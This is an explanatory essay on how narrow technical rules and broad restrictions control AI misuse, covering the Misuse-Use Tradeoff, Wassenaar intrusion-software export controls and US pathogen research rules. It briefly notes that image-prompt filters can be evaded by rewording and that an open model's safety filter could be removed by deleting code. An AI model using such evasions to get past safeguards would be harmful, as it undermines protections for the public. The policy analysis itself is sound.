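# Narrow technical rules and broad restrictions as controls on AI misuse

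## What makes a control on AI narrow or broad

Governments and AI companies use laws, export licences, required tests before a model's release, and software that blocks certain requests to stop people from misusing AI systems. Much of this effort aims to prevent biological attacks that could kill very large numbers of people and cyberattacks that could disable important computer systems. The controls differ greatly in reach. A filter that stops a model from writing working attack code affects one kind of request, while a licence requirement on a whole model affects everyone who would have used it, including hospitals and antivirus firms.

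A *narrow rule* is a control whose trigger and prohibition name a specific technical act, output, dataset or test result. A *broad restriction* covers a whole model, company, field or class of users, regardless of use. Many real controls fall in between. Arguments about controls are usually about how much misuse they prevent and how much legitimate work they stop, especially work that protects people from that misuse.

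### Misuse, dual use and defensive research

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) defines misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". The word "intentional" excludes accidents and incompetence. Anderljung and Hazell, policy researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, concede that "harmful" is a value-laden word and keep to cases that large parts of society would condemn.

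Misuse is hard to single out because so much of the technology is *dual use*, meaning that it can serve both attack and defence, or both harm and benefit. In cybersecurity, the usual example is the search for vulnerabilities, flaws in software that let an intruder in. An AI system does the same search whether the user wants to exploit the flaws or repair them. In the life sciences, an example is MegaSyn, a program that proposes new molecules as drug candidates and normally marks down those it predicts to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers changed it to favour toxic molecules instead. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, the modified program listed more than 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be toxic, some with a predicted lethality above that of the nerve agent VX. An attacker would still have had to make and spread the substance.

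*Defensive research* develops ways to protect against threats. In biology it yields vaccines, diagnostics and screening tests; in cybersecurity it finds vulnerabilities and produces patches, the software updates that close them. Defenders often need the same information as attackers. A team working on an antidote to new toxins has good reason to ask a model which molecules are toxic, and a security professional may ask how best to break into a network because its owner has hired them to find out.

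Delaying defenders' access to AI also does harm. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner describes the period before a dangerous capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", in which society can put defences in place. Toner's examples of what the newest models might contribute during that time include AI-based cyberdefence and AI-assisted disease monitoring. If Toner is right, a control that shuts out both attackers and defenders for a year keeps defenders from making full use of that year to prepare.

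### Four respects in which a control can be narrow

A control can be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The table shows the two ends of the range. An exploit, in the first row, is code that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

| | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger: the fact that brings the control into force | A request for a working exploit | The size of the model, or the buyer's country |
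| What the control forbids | One kind of output | Any release, sale or use of the model |
| Whom it binds | People on a list of known offenders | Every user, or every company in a field |
| How exceptions work | Ready approval for people with a checked identity and purpose | A separate official decision each time, or no exceptions |

Anderljung and Hazell's proposal for drug-discovery models shows that a control can be narrow in some of the four respects and broad in others. Users would reach the model only through an online interface, and a filter would withhold any compound above a set level of toxicity. Researchers working on countermeasures could apply for approval to see those results. The trigger and the prohibition are both narrow, the filter binds every user, and the approval process gives defenders a way to get the withheld results. But the scheme depends on a broad restriction,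 because nobody may download the model. A filter offers little protection on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. The export controls that the United States placed on AI chips for China in October 2022 were broad in most respects, since they depended on the type of chip and its destination and also affected buyers with harmless purposes.

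Two controls that often come up in this debate are classifiers and capability thresholds. A *classifier* is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability, measured by tests, at which stated safeguards are required. The trigger is fairly specific, but the safeguards may apply to the whole model.

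A *compute threshold* is a rule for models trained with more than a stated number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. The EU AI Act's threshold is 10^25 FLOP. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) points out that compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The paper therefore describes compute thresholds as a first filter that requires developers above the line to assess their models' risks, with any further duties depending on the assessment. *Licensing* requires official permission before building, releasing or exporting something. Unlike fines and liability, it acts before any harm occurs.

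### Precise rules and general standards

Breadth and vagueness are different, though they are easily confused. A compute threshold is an exact number, and it still covers every use of every model above it. An instruction to refuse "dangerous virology questions" covers much less, but it is very unclear which questions count as dangerous.

Lawyers call a rule *over-inclusive* if it covers cases that its purpose doesn't require it to cover, and *under-inclusive* if it misses cases that its purpose does require it to cover. The same rule can be both. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a filter on the text prompts for an image generator. A user who wants a violent picture can get past the filter by asking for a horse lying in a puddle of red liquid, while a ban on certain words may stop someone who wants a picture of a swimmer doing the breast stroke. They expected such filters to block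 many more legitimate uses than harmful ones.

The classic treatment of how exact a rule should be is much older than modern AI. Colin Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, asked when an airline pilot should have to stop flying, and compared three ways of writing the rule:

- No one may fly a commercial aircraft after turning 60.
- No one may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident.
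- No one may fly who falls into certain categories, which long tables define by age, blood pressure, eyesight, hours in the air and so on.

Diver judged such formulations by three qualities. A rule is *transparent* if its words have a settled meaning for the people it addresses, *accessible* if they can apply it without much effort, and *congruent* if applying it produces the result the policymaker wanted. The age limit is transparent and accessible, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones flying. "Unreasonable risk" looks congruent, but people will interpret it very differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately, but they are laborious to use.

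Exceptions are not an easy solution. If the authorities keep the age limit but exempt fit pilots over 60, they must define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, a weightlifting and running test measures the wrong thing, and a full medical definition brings back the tables. Anyone who writes an exemption for "legitimate security researchers" into a control on AI faces the same difficulty.

Making a rule more precise replaces one kind of error with another. Diver wrote that the typical error with an exact rule is misspecification, in which the drafter drew the line in the wrong place, while the typical error with a vague rule is misapplication, in which officials or the public misread a sound aim. Which error is worse depends on the setting. Diver expected exact wording where offences are easy to conceal, or where officials must settle many cases with few resources. He expected more flexible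 or more intricate rules where a wrong classification does serious damage. He also explained that standards for granting licences tend to be vaguer than prohibitions because a prohibition addresses a single act, whereas an official who grants a licence has to predict future conduct and weigh a large and complicated set of consequences.

Louis Kaplow's 1992 article *Rules Versus Standards* distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while a judge or regulator decides the content of a standard afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so writing a rule is worthwhile when the same situation arises often. By this reasoning, a service that answers millions of requests needs rules, while an agency that decides on a handful of powerful models a year can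 judge each one individually. Classifiers fit this scheme only partly, because they are as easy to apply as rules but have no written boundary for users to read, and so give users little of the certainty of a written rule.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises on American administrative law, generally favoured precision and urged one agency after another to put its working standards into published rules. For the most advanced AI models, Schuett and colleagues instead recommend that lawmakers start by requiring adherence to high-level principles, such as that systems "should be safe and secure", along with some specific rules, and make the regime more rule-based over time. They argue that specific rules are suitable when people understand the risks well and the required conduct clearly reduces them. In 2024 they thought that AI met neither condition. Laboratory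 biosafety meets both, and the American manual on the subject even specifies where to put the sinks for handwashing.

Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that principles give companies less certainty, cost more to enforce and leave companies to interpret their own duties, so regulators and third parties would have to monitor those interpretations closely. Their recommendation also depends on several assumptions, including that safety practices are immature, that developers know more than regulators, and that developers can cope with uncertain rules. They accept that readers who reject these assumptions may prefer a regime with more rules. Regulation can also become less specific over time. The US nuclear regulator started with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after it had become clear that the requirements could not prevent major accidents such as Three Mile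 Island and were still overly burdensome. Exact requirements are also prone to gaming, and Schuett and colleagues cite the Volkswagen diesel emissions scandal as an example.

### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell offer a way to put numbers on over- and under-inclusion. Nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI, they observe, also hinders good ones, and they call the balance between the two the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They express it as a product:

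Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The **Value Ratio** describes the technology before anyone intervenes. It has two factors:

- the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses;
- the average harm of a misuse divided by the average benefit of a legitimate use, counting effects on third parties in both cases.

The **Targetedness Ratio** describes the control. It also has two factors:

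- the percentage of misuses that the control catches divided by the percentage of legitimate uses that it wrongly catches;
- the average effect on the misuses it catches divided by the average effect on the legitimate uses it catches, where "effect" means the share of the harm or benefit that the control removes.

The paper's text mistakenly defines the Targetedness Ratio as the percentage fall in the value of use divided by the percentage fall in harm, which is the inverse of its equation. The equation is correct because it gives better-aimed controls a higher number. With the ratio defined that way, the whole product equals the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so a control does more good than damage when the product is above 1.

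Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are legitimate. A filter that blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the legitimate ones would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 legitimate ones. Although the filter is very accurate by ordinary standards, about 99 of every 100 requests it blocks are legitimate, because legitimate requests are so much more common.

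Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a misuse does compared with the good a legitimate use does. Assume that a block is equally effective in both cases, so that the last factor is 1. The filter stops 99 misuses but also blocks 9,999 legitimate uses, and 9,999 divided by 99 is 101. It therefore does more good than harm only if an average misuse does more than 101 times as much harm as an average legitimate use does good. If the false-positive rate rises to 10%, the filter blocks 99,990 legitimate uses and the threshold rises to 1,010.

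If the average legitimate request is worth one dollar, and each harmful request has a one-in-a-million chance of leading to an attack that does a billion dollars of damage, the expected harm per harmful request is $1,000. That easily justifies the filter with 1% false positives but falls just short of justifying the one with 10%. Nobody knows the true probabilities, and someone who expects an attack to cost a hundred billion dollars would accept either filter. The false-positive rate determines whether a filter is justified only when estimates of harm fall in the middle range. Real detectors can also perform far worse than the hypothetical filter with 1% false positives. Anderljung and Hazell mention an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text that caught 26% of such text and wrongly flagged 9% of other text, a ratio of about 3, compared with 99 for the hypothetical filter.

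The last factor, the relative effect of a block, matters as much as accuracy. If legitimate users lose only a tenth of the benefit because they can rephrase a question or apply for access, the break-even figure in the first example falls from 101 to about 10. If attackers can find half of what they need elsewhere, it rises from 101 to 202. Vetted access, which makes exceptions for checked users, improves the balance by reducing what legitimate users lose.

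Dangerous requests resemble those of vaccine researchers and security testers far more than they resemble requests for recipes, so a filter's mistakes will tend to fall on defensive work. If the legitimate requests it blocks are worth ten times the average, the filter with 1% false positives has the same break-even figure as the one with 10%, which is 1,010 times the value of an average use. A company that reports only an overall false-positive rate leaves out how valuable the blocked requests were. The formula also omits the cost of building and running the control and any loss of privacy or freedom, although Anderljung and Hazell name both as downsides of intervening.

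### Why controls on capabilities tend to be blunt

Filters, thresholds and licences all limit what people can do with AI. Anderljung and Hazell place such controls at the first stage of a three-stage "Misuse Chain", in which someone gains the capability to do harm, the misuse causes harm, and society responds, for example by punishing the offender. In their view, controls at the first stage are usually the least targeted because they are furthest from the harm. The company that made an image generator often cannot tell what a picture is for, and a language model may produce much the same text for a fraudulent email as for a marketing campaign. By contrast, a social network that removes a fake image can see the image and who is sharing it.

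*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a shorter account of the same argument by Anderljung and Hazell, gives the example of a policy that forbids a language model to write anything related to violence. The policy would prevent some harmful text but also stop people from using the model to analyse a war novel. Most criminal law avoids this problem by acting later, on people who have done or attempted something specific. Anderljung and Hazell therefore prefer later measures where these work, and argue for controls on capabilities when some or all of three conditions hold.

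Anderljung and Hazell's first condition is that measures at later stages do too little. Their model case is nuclear weapons, where defence is difficult and retaliation is dangerous, so states try to limit who has the weapons at all. Another ground is that the harm is large, either relative to the benefit or in absolute terms. An app built to undress people in photographs does large harm relative to its benefit, so society loses little if a control destroys the product's whole value. Drug-discovery models may do more good than harm overall, but Anderljung and Hazell conclude that the possible harm is grave enough to justify spending heavily on a well-aimed control, a conclusion that favours narrow rules.

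Their remaining condition is that a targeted method exists. A provider can, for instance, look at many of a user's requests before reducing access, so that one odd question is not enough to restrict someone. It can also keep logs, or mark a model's outputs so that others can trace them. Such measures barely affect legitimate users and make it easier to detect and punish misuse later.

The journal version, *Protecting society from AI misuse* (Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel, 2025), keeps the tradeoff and the three conditions but concludes a little more cautiously that controls on capabilities are warranted "in some circumstances" when the conditions hold. It also adds an example of a control outside AI, the screening of DNA orders, which fears of AI-assisted biological weapons have encouraged.

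Anderljung and Hazell warn that if rules and detection methods are too precise, offenders can stay just within the rules and still do harm. Drivers who know the locations of speed cameras slow down only there, and tax authorities tend not to disclose how they detect fraud. Similarly, Diver reported that many regulators thought vague penalties deter better than exact ones when the actual penalties are modest.

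This is in tension with Diver's main argument for transparency, that people comply more readily with a rule they can understand. A clear line helps a security researcher who wants to stay within the rules, but it also helps an attacker who wants to know how far he can go. Diver's distinction between external rules, which address the public, and internal rules, which tell officials how to enforce them, offers a partial answer, because he saw less need for internal rules to be transparent. An AI company could likewise publish what it forbids and how to obtain an exception, but keep secret the signals its classifier looks for. Users would then know the rule but could not check whether the company applies it as written. Somebody outside the company would need access to the secret parts to check that.

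## Export controls on intrusion software, 2013 to 2022

Governments tried to write a narrow rule for hacking tools years before AI models could write exploits. They used export controls, which the United States also applied in June 2026 to two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic. An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a listed item abroad, but doesn't ban the sale. Many countries coordinate their lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group founded in 1996 that grew from 41 to 42 member states when India joined in December 2017. Members agree by consensus on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. The common list has no legal force, so each state has to write it into its own law.

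In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software" to their export control list. Britain and France negotiated it. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) traces the entry to the Arab Spring, which revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software from Western companies. Wolf (2016), testifying to Congress as the US Commerce Department's head of export administration, named three companies whose products the entry was meant to cover: Hacking Team in Italy, Gamma (the maker of FinFisher) in Germany and Vupen in France. Hacking Team and Gamma sold spyware to governments, and Vupen sold exploits.

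### What the definition covered

Software counted as intrusion software if it met two conditions. First, it was designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a computer's protective measures. Second, it extracted or altered data, or changed a program's "standard execution path" so that the program would run instructions from outside. The definition excluded debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost devices.

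The members controlled equipment and programs made specifically to create, run, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. In export law, "technology" includes technical data and assistance, so a detailed email about how an exploit works can be an export. Intrusion software itself needed no licence. Wolf explained that otherwise anyone with an infected computer could become an exporter by forwarding an email.

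Ordinary security work came under these entries because defensive code often does the same things as attack code. Researchers typically prove that a flaw is real by making the vulnerable program open something harmless, such as the Windows calculator. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, pointed out that this diverts the program from its standard path. On that reading, most such demonstrations were intrusion software, and the tools for producing them needed licences. Antivirus companies run captured malware in sandboxes, sealed test environments whose purpose is to communicate with it. Bratus argued that the definition also covered a program Cisco had released, which exploited a flaw in the Teslacrypt ransomware so that victims could recover their files.

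McGuire (2016), a vice president of the security company Symantec, told Congress that better technical wording could not solve the problem. Penetration testers, whom a system's owner hires to try to break in, use tools with the same functions as a criminal's, and McGuire argued that only the user's intent separates the two. This is a strong objection to controlling these tools, but it doesn't apply to all surveillance technology. The members had also controlled systems for monitoring internet traffic, but only products that performed every function on a list. That control drew far fewer comments when the United States proposed to adopt it.

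### The American draft of 2015

The Commerce Department usually puts Wassenaar changes into force without asking the public first. This time its officials began to fear that the control on technology would harm cyber defence, and in May 2015 they published a draft for comment. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out the terms:

- Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions.
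- Officials would presume against any item that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". A rootkit hides inside a system and alters how it behaves, and a zero-day is a flaw that has no patch yet.
- Penetration-testing products would come under the control, and mass-market security software would lose an existing exemption.

Under the draft, some exports would receive favourable review, including those to American companies' foreign subsidiaries, but the exporter would still have to apply for a licence. American law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Many of Bratus's graduate students were foreign nationals, and he expected the rule to restrict private discussions with them about new flaws.

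The presumption against zero-days would have especially harmed defenders. According to McGuire, most of the flaws penetration testers find are unknown and unpatched, and these are the ones companies most urgently need to discuss with outside experts. Testers also can't describe in advance what they will find, so McGuire doubted that Symantec could write a proper licence application.

The department received more than 260 comments in 60 days, and Wolf said virtually all were negative. The main objections were that the definition was too broad, that licensing would burden legitimate business, and that the control on technology could cripple research. McGuire estimated that Symantec, which then filed fewer than a dozen licence applications a year, would need about 1,000 new licences at the start. Google expected to need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google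 critical of proposed security tool export controls*. Both companies opposed the draft, and their figures were forecasts for a rule that never took effect.

A better-documented effect occurred in Japan, which had already adopted the 2013 text. HP's Zero Day Initiative sponsored Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest planned for Tokyo in November 2015. The programme bought the flaws that contestants demonstrated and immediately passed the details to the manufacturers. HP withdrew, and its manager for threat research told Threatpost that there was no clear way to get licences as quickly as the contest required. The organiser called the withdrawal the first "bona fide research casualty" of the new wording (Ruiu 2015, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)*).

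According to McGuire, Japan's version had broad exemptions for security products and research, but HP's lawyers still could not find a safe way to proceed. HP and Ruiu found Canada's rules much clearer. Threatpost reported that HP had spent more than a million dollars on legal advice about Wassenaar, which the company would not confirm. The withdrawal was temporary. Gorenc (2017) announced in *Mobile Pwn2Own 2017 Returns to Tokyo* that the Zero Day Initiative would run the contest in Tokyo in November 2017. That was a month before Wassenaar's members amended the text, so the amendments can't explain the contest's return.

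### The case for the first text

Some people who wanted to protect security research nevertheless thought the 2013 text was sound. Anderson, in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, compared the wording with the brochures and manuals of surveillance companies and concluded that it was narrow. It covered the consoles, servers and infection devices that Hacking Team and FinFisher sold to governments. It did not cover Metasploit, a popular penetration-testing tool, because Wassenaar exempts software that is generally available to the public. Anderson also thought vulnerability research fell outside the text, and urged officials not to stretch it to cover exploits.

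On this view, much of the trouble came from the American draft, which withdrew the mass-market exemption. The EFF, a digital-rights group, similarly complained that the draft went beyond both Wassenaar's requirements and the British version. Van Diepen (2016), a State Department official, accepted that the draft had "missed the mark" but noted that most other Wassenaar members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy".

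That record is weaker evidence than it seems. No other government had asked its industry for comments on a proposed rule, as Wolf told the hearing recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Wassenaar* (2017), and much of the security industry was American. Some of the breadth also came from the international Wassenaar text, including the words "communication with", which brought in sandboxes. Wolf told the hearing that officials had at first expected the entry to affect very few products, but later realised that others could reasonably read it much more broadly. The text was narrow only if each country's officials chose to read it as Anderson did, and a company planning an export could not count on that.

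### The 2017 amendments

The United States could soften its own rule, but Google (2015) argued that only the Wassenaar members, at their annual meeting, could fix the scope of the control. In March 2016 the Commerce Secretary announced that the United States would ask the other members to remove the intrusion-software entries. All of them had to agree, and 31 countries were already applying the control.

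The American negotiators also needed better technical advice. Before agreeing to the control, the Commerce Department had shown the original proposal to a volunteer committee of industry experts, which raised no objection. McGuire told the House hearing that, as far as Symantec knew, the committee had no members from the cybersecurity industry, and that the final wording differed from what the committee had seen. From June 2016, Iain Mulholland, who had testified for the software company VMware, and Katie Moussouris, the founder of a security company, took part in the technical talks as outside specialists. Moussouris described the work in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, published in The Hill.

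The members rejected narrower language in December 2016. They revise the list only once a year, so the negotiators had to wait until December 2017, when the members accepted the changes below. The last column lists the main groups each change helped.

| What the entry controls | 2013 text | 2017 text | Whom the change freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment and software | "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software | Makers of tools that only communicate with malware to study it, such as sandboxes |
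| Technology | No exemption for defensive exchanges | A note exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" | Researchers who report flaws, and teams that share details of an attack |
| Software | No exemption for updates | A note exempts software limited to basic updates that the system's owner or administrator authorises | Suppliers of ordinary updates and patches |

Moussouris wrote that under the old text, licence paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack such as the WannaCry worm by days or weeks. The exemption for incident response addressed the risk of such a delay.

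The exemptions are narrower than their names suggest. "Vulnerability disclosure" means identifying or reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Two researchers who privately compare techniques would not qualify if neither is responsible for a fix. Many of the paid training courses that Bratus had worried about would not qualify either. The definition of intrusion software did not change, and the words "generation" and "delivery" remained, so penetration-testing platforms could still need licences. Hinck pointed out that it was still unclear how the controls applied to legitimate tools outside the two exempt activities. Under another note, the authorities kept the right to check that people who relied on an exemption qualified for it.

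### The American licence exception

The United States did not adopt the amended control until October 2021. Its rule used the 2017 wording and added a licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets exporters send controlled items without applying for a licence if they meet certain conditions (Federal Register, *Information Security Controls*, 2021). The rule took effect on March 7, 2022 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*). In May, the Commerce Department revised the exception in response to comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Information Security Controls*, 2022).

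As published in October 2021, ACE covered most countries but had four main limits:

- It did not apply to a few countries under the tightest American restrictions.
- It excluded government customers in a longer list of countries of concern, with some allowances for police and incident-response teams in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan.
- It excluded private customers in countries that raised national-security concerns or were under an American arms embargo. Banks, insurers, medical institutions and American subsidiaries could still receive intrusion-related items, and the exclusion did not apply to vulnerability disclosure or incident response.
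- Exporters could not use it if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone would use the item against a system without its owner's permission.

The last limit addresses the problem of intent that McGuire had raised. The technical description still determines which items are listed, but the customer and the expected use determine whether an exporter must apply for a license. The rule also dropped the presumption against licensing zero-days and rootkits. ACE let professors share controlled technology with most foreign students in the United States, but not with nationals of the most tightly restricted countries.

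In 2021 the Commerce Department expected the new rule to produce 170 licence applications a year from all exporters, whereas Symantec alone had expected to need about 1,000 licences under the 2015 draft. The department and Symantec had opposite interests, but the gap between their estimates is so large that the new rule was very probably much less burdensome. The department put the annual cost at $2,520, which covers only the 84 hours needed to fill in the forms. Exporters also have to work out whether the licence exception ACE applies, which is easier for a large company with its own lawyers than for an independent researcher. The law firm DLA Piper, in *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021), considered the exception so "highly fact-specific" that it would help with only a narrow subset of exports.

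### Effects on the surveillance trade

The controls had at least some effect on the companies they targeted. Just Security reported that Vupen announced it would sell exploits only to approved government agencies in approved countries because of the 2013 change. The announcement doesn't show which sales, if any, the company gave up.

Other companies kept selling. McGuire testified that Italy had given Hacking Team a blanket licence to export worldwide, and that Gamma had opened and closed subsidiaries in several countries, apparently in part to avoid controls. McGuire opposed the whole approach, but Hinck also wrote in 2018 that reports of European companies selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators had continued. The controls did not end the trade, though these cases can't show how many sales they prevented.

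The 2013 text covered Hacking Team's products, but the Italian authorities chose to let the company sell them, so better wording would not have changed the outcome in Italy. Anderson had expected this trade to be relatively easy to police, because government spyware depends on the seller for updates and support, which lets the seller keep track of who is using it. But that helps only if licensing officials refuse dangerous sales and require companies to check on their customers.

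The problems with the American draft also delayed action against the surveillance companies. The United States had no control specifically on intrusion software until March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to one, although its encryption controls already covered many of the products.

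## US rules on research with dangerous pathogens

Most estimates of what the intrusion-software controls would cost came from companies that opposed them. The evidence on American rules for dangerous pathogens is better, because a study compared how much research the same amount of money funded before and after the rules tightened. The pathogen rules also use two different triggers that can be compared. The select agent rules apply to a fixed list of organisms and toxins, while a series of policies since 2012 has tried to cover dangerous kinds of experiments.

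### The select agent rules

In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list the biological agents and toxins that could threaten public health, and to set procedures for transferring them. Congress tightened the system after someone mailed anthrax spores in the US in 2001. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 restricted who could have access to the listed agents, and the Bioterrorism Act of 2002 strengthened oversight, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. The Department of Agriculture keeps a list for threats to animals and plants.

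The rules have an exact trigger, since a laboratory either holds a listed organism or does not, but the duties they impose are broad and cover vaccine research as much as any other work with the organism. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Grant collected complaints from scientists who worked under the rules. Researchers had to record precise volumes and submit them to the authorities even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. In 1998, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious-disease institute, got clearance for the highest-security laboratory in about a month. New staff later waited six to nine months before they could even train in a laboratory one level below. Hensley's group also spent nine months trying to get a sample of the virus that killed an American soldier in Afghanistan. Other countries had copied the American laws, and foreign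 partners had become hesitant to share.

Officials later put 11 of the listed pathogens, including those that cause anthrax, smallpox, plague and Ebola, into a "Tier 1" with stricter background checks and monitoring, and removed some bureaucratic requirements for the others, according to The Scientist's *Newly blacklisted pathogens*.

### What the rules cost anthrax and Ebola research

In 2010 Dias and colleagues published a study of these effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). They analysed the published research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules did not cover. By several measures the regulated fields were thriving: after 2002 they had more papers, more authors and more newcomers, and more organisations worked together. But funding had grown much faster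 than output. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the American laws, gives the numbers of papers per million dollars of research funding:

| Organism | Before the laws | After the laws | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The cost of *Klebsiella* papers also rose, so something other than the select agent rules was raising costs. If it affected all three fields equally, the remaining increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

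Even those figures probably overstate the effect of the rules. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable surge in biodefence funding, and a field that receives such a surge may spend much of it on buildings, equipment and new teams that take years to publish. The review also cautions against attributing the whole rise to regulation. Still, the scientists' accounts make it hard to believe that the burden was small. Some told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study at Carnegie Mellon University, that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on guards, cameras and walls.

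Dias and colleagues also found that authors left select agent research at a higher rate after the laws, while the rate for *Klebsiella* research did not rise. American and foreign scientists published more joint papers on Ebola but fewer on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria, the kind of anthrax research in which a theft would matter least.

Papers per dollar is a crude measure of defence. It counts a minor paper and a vaccine breakthrough equally, and it leaves out any thefts or attacks that the rules prevented. Some scientists had feared that the laws would hinder work on countermeasures enough to make the country more vulnerable. The study doesn't support a fear that strong, because output rose, but taxpayers paid far more for each paper.

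### The 2014 pause on gain-of-function research

A list of organisms does not distinguish routine work from an experiment that makes a pathogen more dangerous. This gap led to a public controversy in late 2011, when government advisers reviewed two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. In both studies, scientists had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which are commonly used as a stand-in for humans in flu research.

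*Gain-of-function* research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Most of these experiments are harmless, and governments have struggled to define the dangerous ones. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces the early attempts to do so. The table adds the two latest attempts and leaves out some intermediate policies.

| Measure | Organisms | Experiments covered | Consequence |
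|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 dual-use policy | 15 listed agents and toxins | Seven effects, such as making the agent spread more easily | The funding agency assesses risks and safeguards |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, MERS and SARS viruses | Work reasonably expected to make the virus more harmful, or more transmissible by the respiratory route, in mammals | No federal money without a waiver |
| 2017 framework | Any pathogen | Work expected to enhance a pathogen into one that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | Review above the funding agency |
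| May 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Seven outcomes, if they could cause "significant societal consequences" | Funding suspended or ended |
| July 2026 policy | Any harmful biological agent | Seven outcomes, if they could cause "significant negative societal consequences" | Funding banned, with outside review of possible cases |

The White House announced the pause in October 2014, after a series of accidents at leading government laboratories. Staff had shipped live anthrax that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of these accidents involved gain-of-function work, but they weakened the claim that the best laboratories could reliably contain it.

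The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists, had argued that researchers should limit the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks, benefits and safer alternatives. The case for pausing before defining precise rules is that a delayed experiment can still be done later, but nobody can recall a virus that has escaped and begun to spread. Without a pause, researchers and grant officers would also have to settle unclear cases themselves while the work continued. A rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that the research was essential and could be done safely, and that its results were often too unexpected for anyone to weigh the risks and benefits accurately. If so, a pause that waits for a precise assessment could last a very long time.

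Two limits reduced the amount of research that the 2014 pause held up. The pause covered only three groups of viruses, and the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Useful work that could wait for the new policy did not qualify for an exemption. The government used the time for two international symposia, a commissioned risk-benefit analysis and a study by its biosecurity advisers. HHS lifted its part of the pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began.

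### Who judged the borderline projects

A project could also avoid the pause if officials decided that it fell outside the definition. The best-known example is a grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, to EcoHealth Alliance, which worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 EcoHealth described plans to infect mice with hybrid coronaviruses. The mice carried a human version of the receptor that such viruses use to enter cells. The Intercept (2021) reported that an NIH grants specialist and the agency's programme officer for coronaviruses wrote that the experiments "appear to involve research covered under the pause".

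NIH had to decide whether research under its own grant came under the pause, and it concluded that the research did not. It required the work to stop if a hybrid virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the reviewers as an ad hoc committee of NIH scientists who relied on assumptions and avoided deeper checks. U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and its wording is harsh, but its account is based on released government emails. NIH has since said that the viruses in this project were too genetically different to have produced the one that causes COVID-19.

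The 2017 framework moved the final decision to the department above the funding agency. It determined which experiments to cover by the pathogen they were expected to produce, whatever the starting organism. Some researchers objected that nobody can know a new pathogen's properties in advance. Epstein answers that any rule applied before an experiment has to rely on prediction. The White House guidance behind the framework exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production, including the fast-growing virus strains that manufacturers need.

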